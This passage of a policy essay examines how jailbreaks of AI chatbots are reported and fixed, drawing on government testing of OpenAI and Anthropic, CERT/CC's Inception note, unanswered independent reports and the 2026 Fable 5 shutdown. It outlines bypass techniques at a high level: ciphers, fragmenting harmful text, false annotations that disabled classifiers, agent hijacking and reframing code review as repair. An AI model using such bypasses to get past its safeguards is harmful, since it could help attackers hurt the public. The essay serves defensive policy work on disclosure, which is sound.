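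It is also hard to tell whether a fix has worked, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time and a jailbreak may succeed on only some attempts. If a jailbreak worked on a tenth of attempts before the repair, 20 failures in a row afterwards would be weak evidence of a fix, since this would happen about 12% of the time even if Northmere had changed nothing (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). To be 95% confident that the success rate is now below 1%, a tester would need about 300 failures in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even that result would apply only to the original wording, not to similar attacks.

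### One technique, many developers

Software flaws can also affect many companies at once. In 2021, a flaw called Log4Shell turned up in a free component that many products used. The maintainers of a shared component can repair it once and give everyone the new version. Chatbot developers, however, train their models separately on similar material, so each developer has to work out its own fix for the same jailbreak technique.

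An embargo is harder to keep when several developers must fix the same flaw. If five developers each have an independent 80% chance of finishing within 30 days, all five will finish in time only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If any of them miss the deadline, the finder must either wait for the slowest company or publish while people are still exposed to harm from that company's users.

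Some developers may not know about the problem. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found that recipients do not pass reports on to other developers by default, so whoever finds a flaw has to contact each one. The reporting forms range from 7 to 53 fields, and it is often unclear which problems they accept. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that vendors also differ on whether they acknowledge AI-specific flaws at all. *FLARE-AI* offers a single form that can go to several companies and coordinators, including CERT/CC. This can reduce the paperwork, but companies can still ignore the reports.

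### Severity depends on what else is available

A software flaw that lets an attacker into a hospital's computers harms that hospital no matter how many other hospitals have the same flaw. The harm from most jailbreaks depends much more on uplift, the extra help a person gets from the jailbroken chatbot compared with other tools.

The severity of a jailbreak can change even when the jailbreak stays the same. It may fall suddenly when another company releases a capable open-weight model. It may also rise when Northmere upgrades Heron, if the old prompt still works and the answers are now good enough to use. Testers decide whether a method is harmless enough to publish based on current models, but readers will also try it on later ones.

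### Who can protect themselves?

One argument for fully disclosing software flaws is that users can protect themselves before a patch arrives. Someone who learns of a flaw in their email program can switch the program off, disable the affected feature or use another program. This argument barely applies to chatbots, because with a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The people who might be hurt, such as passengers on a train that someone wants to bomb, can't protect themselves by knowing the details of the prompt.

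Lohn and Hoffman recommended informing users as well as vendors, partly because they had a wider range of AI in mind, including face-recognition locks and systems that monitor a company's network. Users of these systems are the potential victims and often have versions adapted to them. The advice makes less sense for the general public using chatbots, but it still makes sense for a business that builds its own product on one, since the business may be able to add a filter or restrict what its customers can ask.

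Their recommendation to share more exploits has held up less well. In 2022 they thought that attacks on AI were too unreliable to be much use in practice, and that demonstrating one was therefore less risky than demonstrating an attack on ordinary software. Some attacks on image recognition may still be that unreliable. But a jailbreak prompt is often just text to copy, and Trim's customers paid for a tool so that they didn't even have to copy it.

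*Securing AI* also describes a British government policy of not disclosing flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing one flaw would not make such software secure. By the same reasoning, UK AISI could stop reporting jailbreaks, since it has broken every system it has tested. But the best-protected models now take much longer to break, so repairs evidently help even when they don't make a model secure.

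### Hosted and downloaded models

A developer can fix a hosted chatbot for every user at once, without waiting for people to install the fix. Project Zero allows software vendors an extra 30 days for that delay. The developer also doesn't release a patch that attackers can study. Attackers can see that an old prompt has stopped working, but not the new classifier, so the 16-day and 40-day figures from the honeypots have no clear equivalent.

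Nobody can recall old copies of an open-weight model. Lohn and Hoffman compare AI systems that nobody will repair with the old Windows XP computers that left Britain's National Health Service exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017. The hospitals wanted to be safe and could have replaced their machines, but someone who keeps an old open-weight model because it is easy to jailbreak does not want to replace it. An embargo only gives the developer of such a model time to improve the next release.

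### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not publish the names of the algorithms, their own methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

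This disclosure gave only the main result. The flaw can't be patched because the weaknesses are in the mathematics, so the only complete remedy is for everyone to move to other algorithms. Complete secrecy would have given most organisations no reason to hurry. The companies could withhold the details because defenders don't need them. A bank, for example, can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

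The announcement does tell attackers that there are weaknesses to find. But two companies had already found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, and the warning gives defenders a chance to act first. Outsiders have to take more on trust than they did in July, when Anthropic published the details of two other cryptographic attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explained that those attacks did not affect any system in use.

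Publishing a headline result about a jailbreak is harder to justify than publishing a similar warning about software, because it rarely gives the public a way to protect themselves. A hospital can buy a different chatbot and a legislator can ask questions, but neither can protect people from the jailbroken chatbot. The comparison with software is closer for other developers, who can strengthen their own safeguards before anyone publishes the method.

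### Which norms carry over?

The software security norm of reporting privately to the developer, with the full method, applies almost unchanged to jailbreaks, but governments may be tempted to make exceptions. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) discusses the US process for keeping some software flaws secret for use in offensive hacking. An intelligence agency might likewise prefer that a foreign chatbot stay easy to jailbreak. A testing body that shares staff or information with such an agency would need to say whether it always reports jailbreaks to the developer or allows exceptions.

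Disclosure deadlines are also worth keeping because some developers ignore private reports, but "fixed" needs a new definition. For software, it usually means that the attack no longer works. For a jailbreak, the tester and developer would have to agree on a success rate, a number of attempts and a set of reworded versions to try, and check how many harmless requests the new safeguard blocks. UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have proposed adapting software's disclosure programmes to safeguard bypasses, and any such programme will face this problem early. When a jailbreak affects several developers, someone also has to coordinate disclosure among them, as CERT/CC does for software.

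The software security norm of publishing everything when the deadline expires fails for jailbreaks. Project Zero can defend it because the threat of publication gets most vendors to fix their bugs in time, and because users who learn the details can take precautions. If a developer misses the deadline for a jailbreak that gives expert help with chemical weapons, publishing the method would endanger the public. The tester could instead name the developer and report that the jailbreak still works. This would embarrass the company without showing anyone how to misuse its chatbot, although a company that doesn't mind the embarrassment could still leave the jailbreak unfixed.

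## How have developers responded when outsiders reported jailbreaks?

Telling the developer privately protects people only if someone at the company reads the report and acts on it. OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly described fixing many flaws that government testers found, in one case within a business day. Some people who reported jailbreaks without government backing received only an automated reply or no reply at all. Most large developers have no proper channel for jailbreak reports.

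### Government testers and OpenAI

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws CAISI found in July in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the systems the agent could reach during a session, and then pose as the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

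CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use the traditional software flaws because other protections blocked them. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in an attack that worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

That is the fastest repair in any of these cases, but it is weak evidence of how fast a company can fix a jailbreak. The victim would have been the user, which gave OpenAI a strong commercial reason to hurry. The attack also needed several faults at once, so fixing any one of them was enough to stop it, and at least some were faults that engineers can find and correct in a particular piece of code.

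OpenAI's work with UK AISI on biological misuse is a better comparison. Starting in May 2025, UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks of the safeguards that OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. They met about once a week until the products came out in July and August.

OpenAI responded to more than a dozen detailed reports from UK AISI by changing parts of the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, and training some classifiers further. Some of the faults the testers found were configurations in which harmful material could enter or leave the product without triggering the moderation checks, so even a perfect classifier would have missed it.

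OpenAI showed UK AISI's testers the private reasoning of its monitoring models and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the flaws would have been much harder to find without this help, which an ordinary attacker would not get. By the end of the testing, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. Developing a universal jailbreak then took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

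### Anthropic's redesign

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several weaknesses that the government teams found in the company's Constitutional Classifiers. In early versions, certain false annotations in the text could switch off detection entirely, and Anthropic patched this flaw. Other attacks disguised harmful text with ciphers or broke it into harmless-looking pieces.

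One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. The jailbreak encoded harmful conversations in a way that the company's standard detection missed. Anthropic could have blocked only that exploit, but it chose to address the underlying class of weakness. This is more useful than a quick patch, which an attacker can often get round by rewording the prompt.

Anthropic gave no dates for any of the reports or fixes, so nobody can compare its speed with OpenAI's. At least one problem may still have been unfixed when the post appeared. The testers had recently built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic said only that it was using the result to improve its safeguards.

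Like OpenAI, Anthropic gave the testers unusual access. The testers could work with versions of a model ranging from unprotected to fully protected, and could see the classifiers' scores as they went. An attacker can use a score to see whether a failed attempt came close, which makes the next attempt much better informed. The teams were in touch every day during critical phases.

Both posts are company publicity, and a company chooses which of its repairs to describe. The government bodies did not contradict them. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI thanked the companies for access and referred readers to their posts for details. NIST credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". But the testers also benefit from appearing effective, and neither body published its own list of what it had reported and how long each repair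 took.

In September 2025 the companies identified themselves, after they had fixed most of the weaknesses they described. A developer risks less by admitting a weakness if it can announce the fix at the same time. The public still learned much more than it had from UK AISI's anonymised results in May 2024, when outsiders could not tell which company was responsible for the failures of the model called Green, or whether it had since done anything about them.

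### Government reports in 2026

OpenAI updated its safeguards after UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but Digital Watch reported that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. No other independent team was in a position to say whether the update worked.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, called the model's safeguards "our most robust yet". UK AISI had broken them in every round of testing and, according to Penligent, expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had blocked. OpenAI launched the model anyway. A company can therefore respond promptly to every report and still release a product that the testers expect to break again.

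Anthropic's experience suggests that even a redesign may not fix every weakness. In a later post about its next generation of classifiers, Anthropic wrote that further testing had found its classifiers vulnerable to two broad categories of attack. One splits harmful information into harmless-looking pieces and has the model reassemble them, which closely resembles a weakness that government testers had already reported. The new system had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any Anthropic had tested, and nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it.

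The private channel also depends on good relations between governments. In September 2026, after the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers, Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the company to change the safeguards before launch.

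### Researchers without government standing

Academics at Ben-Gurion University who tested leading chatbots in 2025 found that the companies they warned responded slowly or not at all. They also found that a jailbreak discovered more than seven months earlier still worked on many of the chatbots, according to Futurism.

Seven months is more than twice Project Zero's 90-day deadline. The silence doesn't explain the delay, because the technique was already known and developers could have learned about it without hearing from a university. This counts against the view that publishing a method forces companies to fix it, since many of them evidently hadn't fixed this one.

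Rich Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak by accident in September 2025, while generating training data for another project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Getting the jailbreak to work on one model took two or three hours, and confirming that it worked on three of the four leading models tried took about three days. Barton-Cooper then tried to report it wherever a reporting channel existed.

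xAI, now SpaceXAI, sent only an automated reply when Barton-Cooper reported jailbreaks in October 2025, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The company's bounty programme excluded problems with the model's behaviour and gave an email address for them. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address and attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

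When Barton-Cooper tested 23 models in 2026 with 179 forbidden requests, Grok, which had been among the easiest to jailbreak in late 2025, had become much more resistant. Grok 4.5 gave only one partly harmful answer. SpaceXAI may have read the email and used it without replying, or it may have improved its safeguards for other reasons. FAR.AI still easily found other jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so SpaceXAI had not solved the general problem. Anthropic's newer models gave no harmful answers to the original jailbreak, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 hacking requests when its reasoning mode was off.

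### The CERT case

Another researcher, David Kuszmar, reported a jailbreak named Inception through CERT/CC, the software coordination centre. It worked on many chatbots with almost the same wording. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers Inception and a similar jailbreak found by Jacob Liddle, and lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

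CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published its note on 25 April. The first five companies had 50 days, close to the centre's traditional 45, but X had only 17.

According to the note, various vendors had sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But the note includes a statement from only one vendor, DeepSeek, and lists none as received from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. Some of these companies may have fixed the problem without saying so, or spoken to CERT/CC informally. Customers could not tell from the note which services now blocked the jailbreak.

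DeepSeek took three weeks to reply. It called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and said it would keep improving its protection. The note therefore records DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, but also lists it among the services on which Inception worked. The two entries make sense only if DeepSeek doesn't count a jailbreak as a vulnerability. That view is a basic obstacle to using software's reporting system for chatbots, because a company that holds it can truthfully tell a coordinator that it has nothing to fix.

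Kuszmar went public with a fuller account in July 2026. *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026) said that the bypasses worked on nearly all major language models and called for companies to slow down deployment. In December, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that Kuszmar had found seven jailbreaks in all, that two had worked on Claude, and that Anthropic had marked both as "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market debut, Kuszmar tried Inception again and found Claude vulnerable to the same prompts. Kuszmar also complained that Anthropic did not answer emails about it.

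If Kuszmar is right, the prompts worked 21 months after CERT/CC first warned Anthropic. Anthropic released several new models in that time, so it may have fixed the fault in one and reintroduced it in a later one. Software companies normally guard against this by rerunning old attacks on each new version, and Anthropic probably did something similar.

This is only one person's test, though, and it seems inconsistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and with Barton-Cooper's results on other recent Claude models. The findings could be reconciled if Inception now unblocks only milder material. The answers Kuszmar originally obtained ranged from recipes for petrol bombs, which are easy to find elsewhere, to advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks to be "of low severity on their own". Anthropic might reasonably decide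 not to block a jailbreak that yields only petrol bomb recipes, but describing it as "resolved" would then be misleading.

The table compares the main cases.

| Who reported, and when | Channel | Developer's response | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2025 | Agreement with OpenAI | Fixed within one business day | Type of flaw, success rate and time to fix |
| UK AISI, May to August 2025 | Agreement with OpenAI | Repeated repairs over several months | Types of flaw and of repair |
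| CAISI and UK AISI, up to September 2025 | Agreements with Anthropic | Patches and one redesign, without dates | Types of flaw and of repair |
| UK AISI, spring 2026 | Agreement with OpenAI | Several updates, with the final version unverified | Time to jailbreak GPT-5.5 and the range of requests |
| Kuszmar, March 2025 | CERT/CC | One published statement, from DeepSeek | General technique and affected services |
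| Barton-Cooper, October 2025 | Email to SpaceXAI | Automated reply | That the report went unanswered |

### Where can someone report a jailbreak?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the channels through which outsiders could report jailbreaks in August 2026. Both have a stake in the subject, because Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and Barton-Cooper had submitted a report that went unanswered. But they quote the companies' own rules, which anyone can look up.

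| Developer | Channel for jailbreaks | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks, open to researchers it accepts | Agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic, weapons | Bounty, open to researchers it accepts | Agreement covers even resolved jailbreaks |
| Anthropic, hacking | Unpaid programme for Claude Fable 5, open to anyone | No agreement, and publication once the timing is settled |
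| Google DeepMind | None in its disclosure programme, only feedback options in the product | None stated |
| Meta | None in its disclosure programme | None stated |
| SpaceXAI | None in its bounty, only an email address | None stated |

The bounties cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be admitted and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and the company grades their findings against criteria they can't see. The programmes at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI deal with conventional security problems, such as stolen company data or access to someone else's account. Someone who can get a chatbot to explain nerve agents may therefore have no programme to report it to.

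Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool, because fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It points people to the feedback options in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints, neither of which has a place to describe the method. The button lets the user label an answer as unsafe but gives no acknowledgement, and the form says that filling it in doesn't guarantee any action.

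The NDAs at OpenAI and Anthropic keep participants from posting a working jailbreak before it is fixed, but they also last long after the fix. Anthropic's covers "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" unless the company consents. If a researcher reports a jailbreak to OpenAI and then finds that it also works on Claude, it is unclear whether they may warn Anthropic. A rule meant to protect the public could therefore leave Claude's users exposed, along with anyone those users might harm.

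Some people refuse to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, most commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, were critical. One wrote that the work was of great interest but that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Forum comments are poor evidence of how many capable researchers stay away, but those who do have no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak, and some jailbreakers post their findings on X. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate channels that pay well, somebody might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

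Anthropic's newer programme for hacking jailbreaks is much more open than its biology programme, and it lets participants report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened it because of pressure from the US government, which had cut off access to Fable 5 over an alleged hacking jailbreak. The timing fits their explanation. The only other plausible reason for Anthropic to demand more secrecy for biology than for hacking may be that a leaked biological method could do more lasting harm.

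The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked at bounties and disclosure in its summer 2026 index. For risk assessment, it gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. This category is too broad to be a good guide to reporting channels. Google got the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for jailbreak reports, even though it excludes jailbreaks from its own bounty programme.

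### Why a company might not answer

The number of reports could itself be a problem. Anyone with an account can get a chatbot to give a rude or alarming answer and report it. Suppose Northmere, the invented maker of Heron, receives 3,000 reports a month and each takes 20 minutes to check. Checking them all would take 1,000 hours a month, the work of about six full-time employees. If ten of the reports describe a universal jailbreak, staff would have to read an average of 300 reports to find each one. A bounty open only to selected researchers avoids most of this work but excludes people like Kuszmar.

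Jailbreak reports are also hard to check because chatbots make things up. The example sent to DeepSeek seemed to reveal the model's internal parameters and its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. DeepSeek concluded that the model had invented both. The jailbreak was real, but an employee in a hurry might have noticed the invented details and dismissed the whole report.

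Companies and researchers often disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. Gleave, who has contacts at many developers, says they listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't promise to act. Sometimes the developer is right, as Google DeepMind arguably was when it pointed out that FAR.AI's leaderboard treated all jailbreaks alike. But a low severity rating benefits the developer, which can then postpone repairs and keep boasting about its safeguards. Honest experts can also underrate a flaw. CAISI initially thought the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent were harmless, and an outsider with less time might have stopped investigating.

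A developer may also leave a jailbreak unfixed because the fix would hurt legitimate users. Willison (2026), a blog by the programmer Simon Willison, quoted an argument that the prompts behind the Fable 5 report worked because they were the kind of requests people make when defending software, and that a model that refused them would be worse at fixing bugs. A developer may look unresponsive when it has considered a report and decided that a fix would do more harm than the jailbreak. It could at least explain that decision to the person who reported it.

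Anthropic's experience gives some support to Google's argument that repairs take a long time. Anthropic had to restructure its classifiers and later found them vulnerable again. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Both can be true, since a company can block the known variants within a month and spend the next year working on the underlying weakness. But slow repairs do not explain why a company fails to acknowledge a report.

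Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that lawyers are part of the reason some developers ignore jailbreak reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's written record of its model's dangers might "later help plaintiffs establish negligence". In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated after public criticism. The testimony shows that OpenAI worries about liability, yet it is one of the two companies that accept jailbreak reports. Ignoring a report is not obviously safer in court, because the sender keeps a copy and a jury might think worse of a company that never opened a warning it received.

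### The cases nobody hears about

Government reporting looks effective in the known cases and independent reporting looks nearly hopeless, partly because of which companies were involved. All the repairs made public in any detail were at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have relatively strong safeguards and large teams working on them, while the automated reply came from xAI. A private citizen might have done better with OpenAI, and CAISI might have waited longer with xAI. Anthropic offers the best comparison because it worked closely with government testers and, by Kuszmar's account, ignored an individual. But the government teams had spent months learning how its safeguards worked, so they could probably supply far more useful reports.

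Researchers also have more reason to speak up when a report is ignored. They have a grievance and are free to publish it, whereas a researcher whose report leads to a quick fix under an NDA may have been paid and may be legally bound to keep quiet. Suppose Northmere receives 200 valid reports in a year, handles 180 of them well and ignores 20. If six of the ignored researchers complain in public and the company writes about three of its successes, outsiders will know of nine cases, two thirds of them failures, even though Northmere handled 90% of the reports well.

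Government testers are probably biased in the opposite direction. They need a company's permission to test its next model, so they have little to gain from publicizing its slow replies. The companies mentioned no such delays in September 2025, and the government bodies left the details to them.

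## What happened when a jailbreak report led the US government to cut off a model?

In June 2026, Amazon researchers privately reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Within days, the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone for almost three weeks. Based on the public evidence, the jailbreak was minor, but hardly anyone outside the companies and the government has read the report, and officials have said little about why they thought the jailbreak was dangerous.

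### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of one model on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws with Anthropic's models, while Fable 5 was released to the public. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release, so the public version depended on its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch.

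The US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given the government advance notice of the launch several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

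The administration learned of the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic gave a different account, saying that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and that other models could do the same things.

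The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that when Amodei realised the letter meant taking the models offline, he rang the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who told him that was the goal.

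### How did the report reach the government?

Most press accounts say Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak on the Thursday, but they differ on who started the process and exactly what Jassy said.

The most detailed account is Herrera and Nolan (2026), *The week that changed AI*, which cites two sources familiar with Amazon. They said that Jassy raised the finding with White House officials on a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. Amazon had already notified Anthropic by then. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies, were a concern.

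Politico's source said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, according to Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. The Financial Times reported that Jassy had discussed only broader concerns about AI, according to *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a blog commentary that is scathing about the order. The commentary's own anonymous source contradicted the Financial Times, saying that the White House asked Amazon to test Fable 5 and that Jassy reported the result to Bessent.

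Amazon said publicly that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it doesn't share the details. This fits a request from the government slightly better than a chance remark, but Amazon may have worded it to fit either. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but it didn't report what they said.

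The simplest way to reconcile the accounts is that the government asked Amazon to look at Fable 5, the researchers told Anthropic and their own managers what they found, and Jassy passed it on. This is a guess, and it would mean the Financial Times was wrong.

It matters who started the tests because Amazon had several interests in the outcome. GeekWire reported that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) pointed out that Amazon also hosts Anthropic's models and sells its own competing ones. A shutdown would hurt Amazon as an investor and might help it as a competitor, though there is no public evidence that Amazon wanted one.

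### What did the researchers get out of the model?

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work and denied that it was a bypass.

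Anthropic's description became slightly less reassuring over time. On 12 June the company mentioned a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This doesn't contradict Moussouris, since a script that tests a fix often has to try the attack the fix should stop. But working exploit code is closer to what the safeguards were supposed to prevent.

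Anthropic then tried the same examples on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that Amazon had found the same behaviour in every frontier model it tested, including one of its own. So the answers in the report gave an attacker almost nothing that other models couldn't already provide.

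It still seems fair to call this a narrow jailbreak, because the safeguards refused the work under one description and allowed it under another. Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the harmful ones, and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who gets some of these probably harmless requests past the classifiers may be no closer to getting help with a real attack.

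But the comparison with weaker models can't show whether the same approach would have got Fable 5 to find something that only a Mythos-class model could find, because the examples were easy enough for the weaker models. *The Once and Future Fable 3* proposed a better test, in which people would use the bypass on Fable 5 to attack real, unpatched software where Mythos has found an exploitable flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. They would not be told where to look, and their results would be compared with those of people using the weaker models. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but the comparisons it published covered only the examples in Amazon's report.

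### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, and by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarised, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts replied that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that there is no known technical fix. Anthropic had said much the same when it launched Fable 5. A government that held every chatbot to this standard would have to take them all offline.

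The government eventually accepted something less. An official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had judged Anthropic's first changes insufficient, which led to further fixes. The heads of the various agencies then gradually approved the result, according to the official.

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained offline, according to Constantin's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government knew who would be using it. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned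 worldwide the next day.

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure applies only to the technique in the report. If 1% of attempts still got through, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). However, that person would also have triggered the classifier dozens of times, and Anthropic said the few answers that got through might not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

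Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws. For the examples in Amazon's report, the fix therefore mostly changed which model would answer. It would matter more for harder code, where Fable 5 might find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

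Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Other coverage, such as Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, also attributed this praise to Anthropic, which benefits from it. The praise is in tension with the official's statement that CAISI had found the first fixes inadequate, though CAISI may have admired the safeguards overall and still wanted this gap closed. But if CAISI thought so highly of the original safeguards, that weakens the case for the order, which came from its own department.

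### What were the government's reasons?

The letter invoked powers to control technology that might reach a foreign military or spy agency. Nearly a week later, the government had given no official explanation, according to an article republished by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria behind the decision, according to the office's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

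Officials did talk to reporters, mostly anonymously. One told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This answers part of Anthropic's complaint about unequal treatment, since a weakness in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous. But many of the other remarks were about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness", and an official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response. Sacks said Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

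Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, made the main on-the-record statement in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler told a House committee the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns, and said other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. When asked about the analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. An official had already told Axios that the government ran its own tests once the problem became apparent. Neither Kessler nor the official said what the tests found, and it is unclear whether they took place before or after the order.

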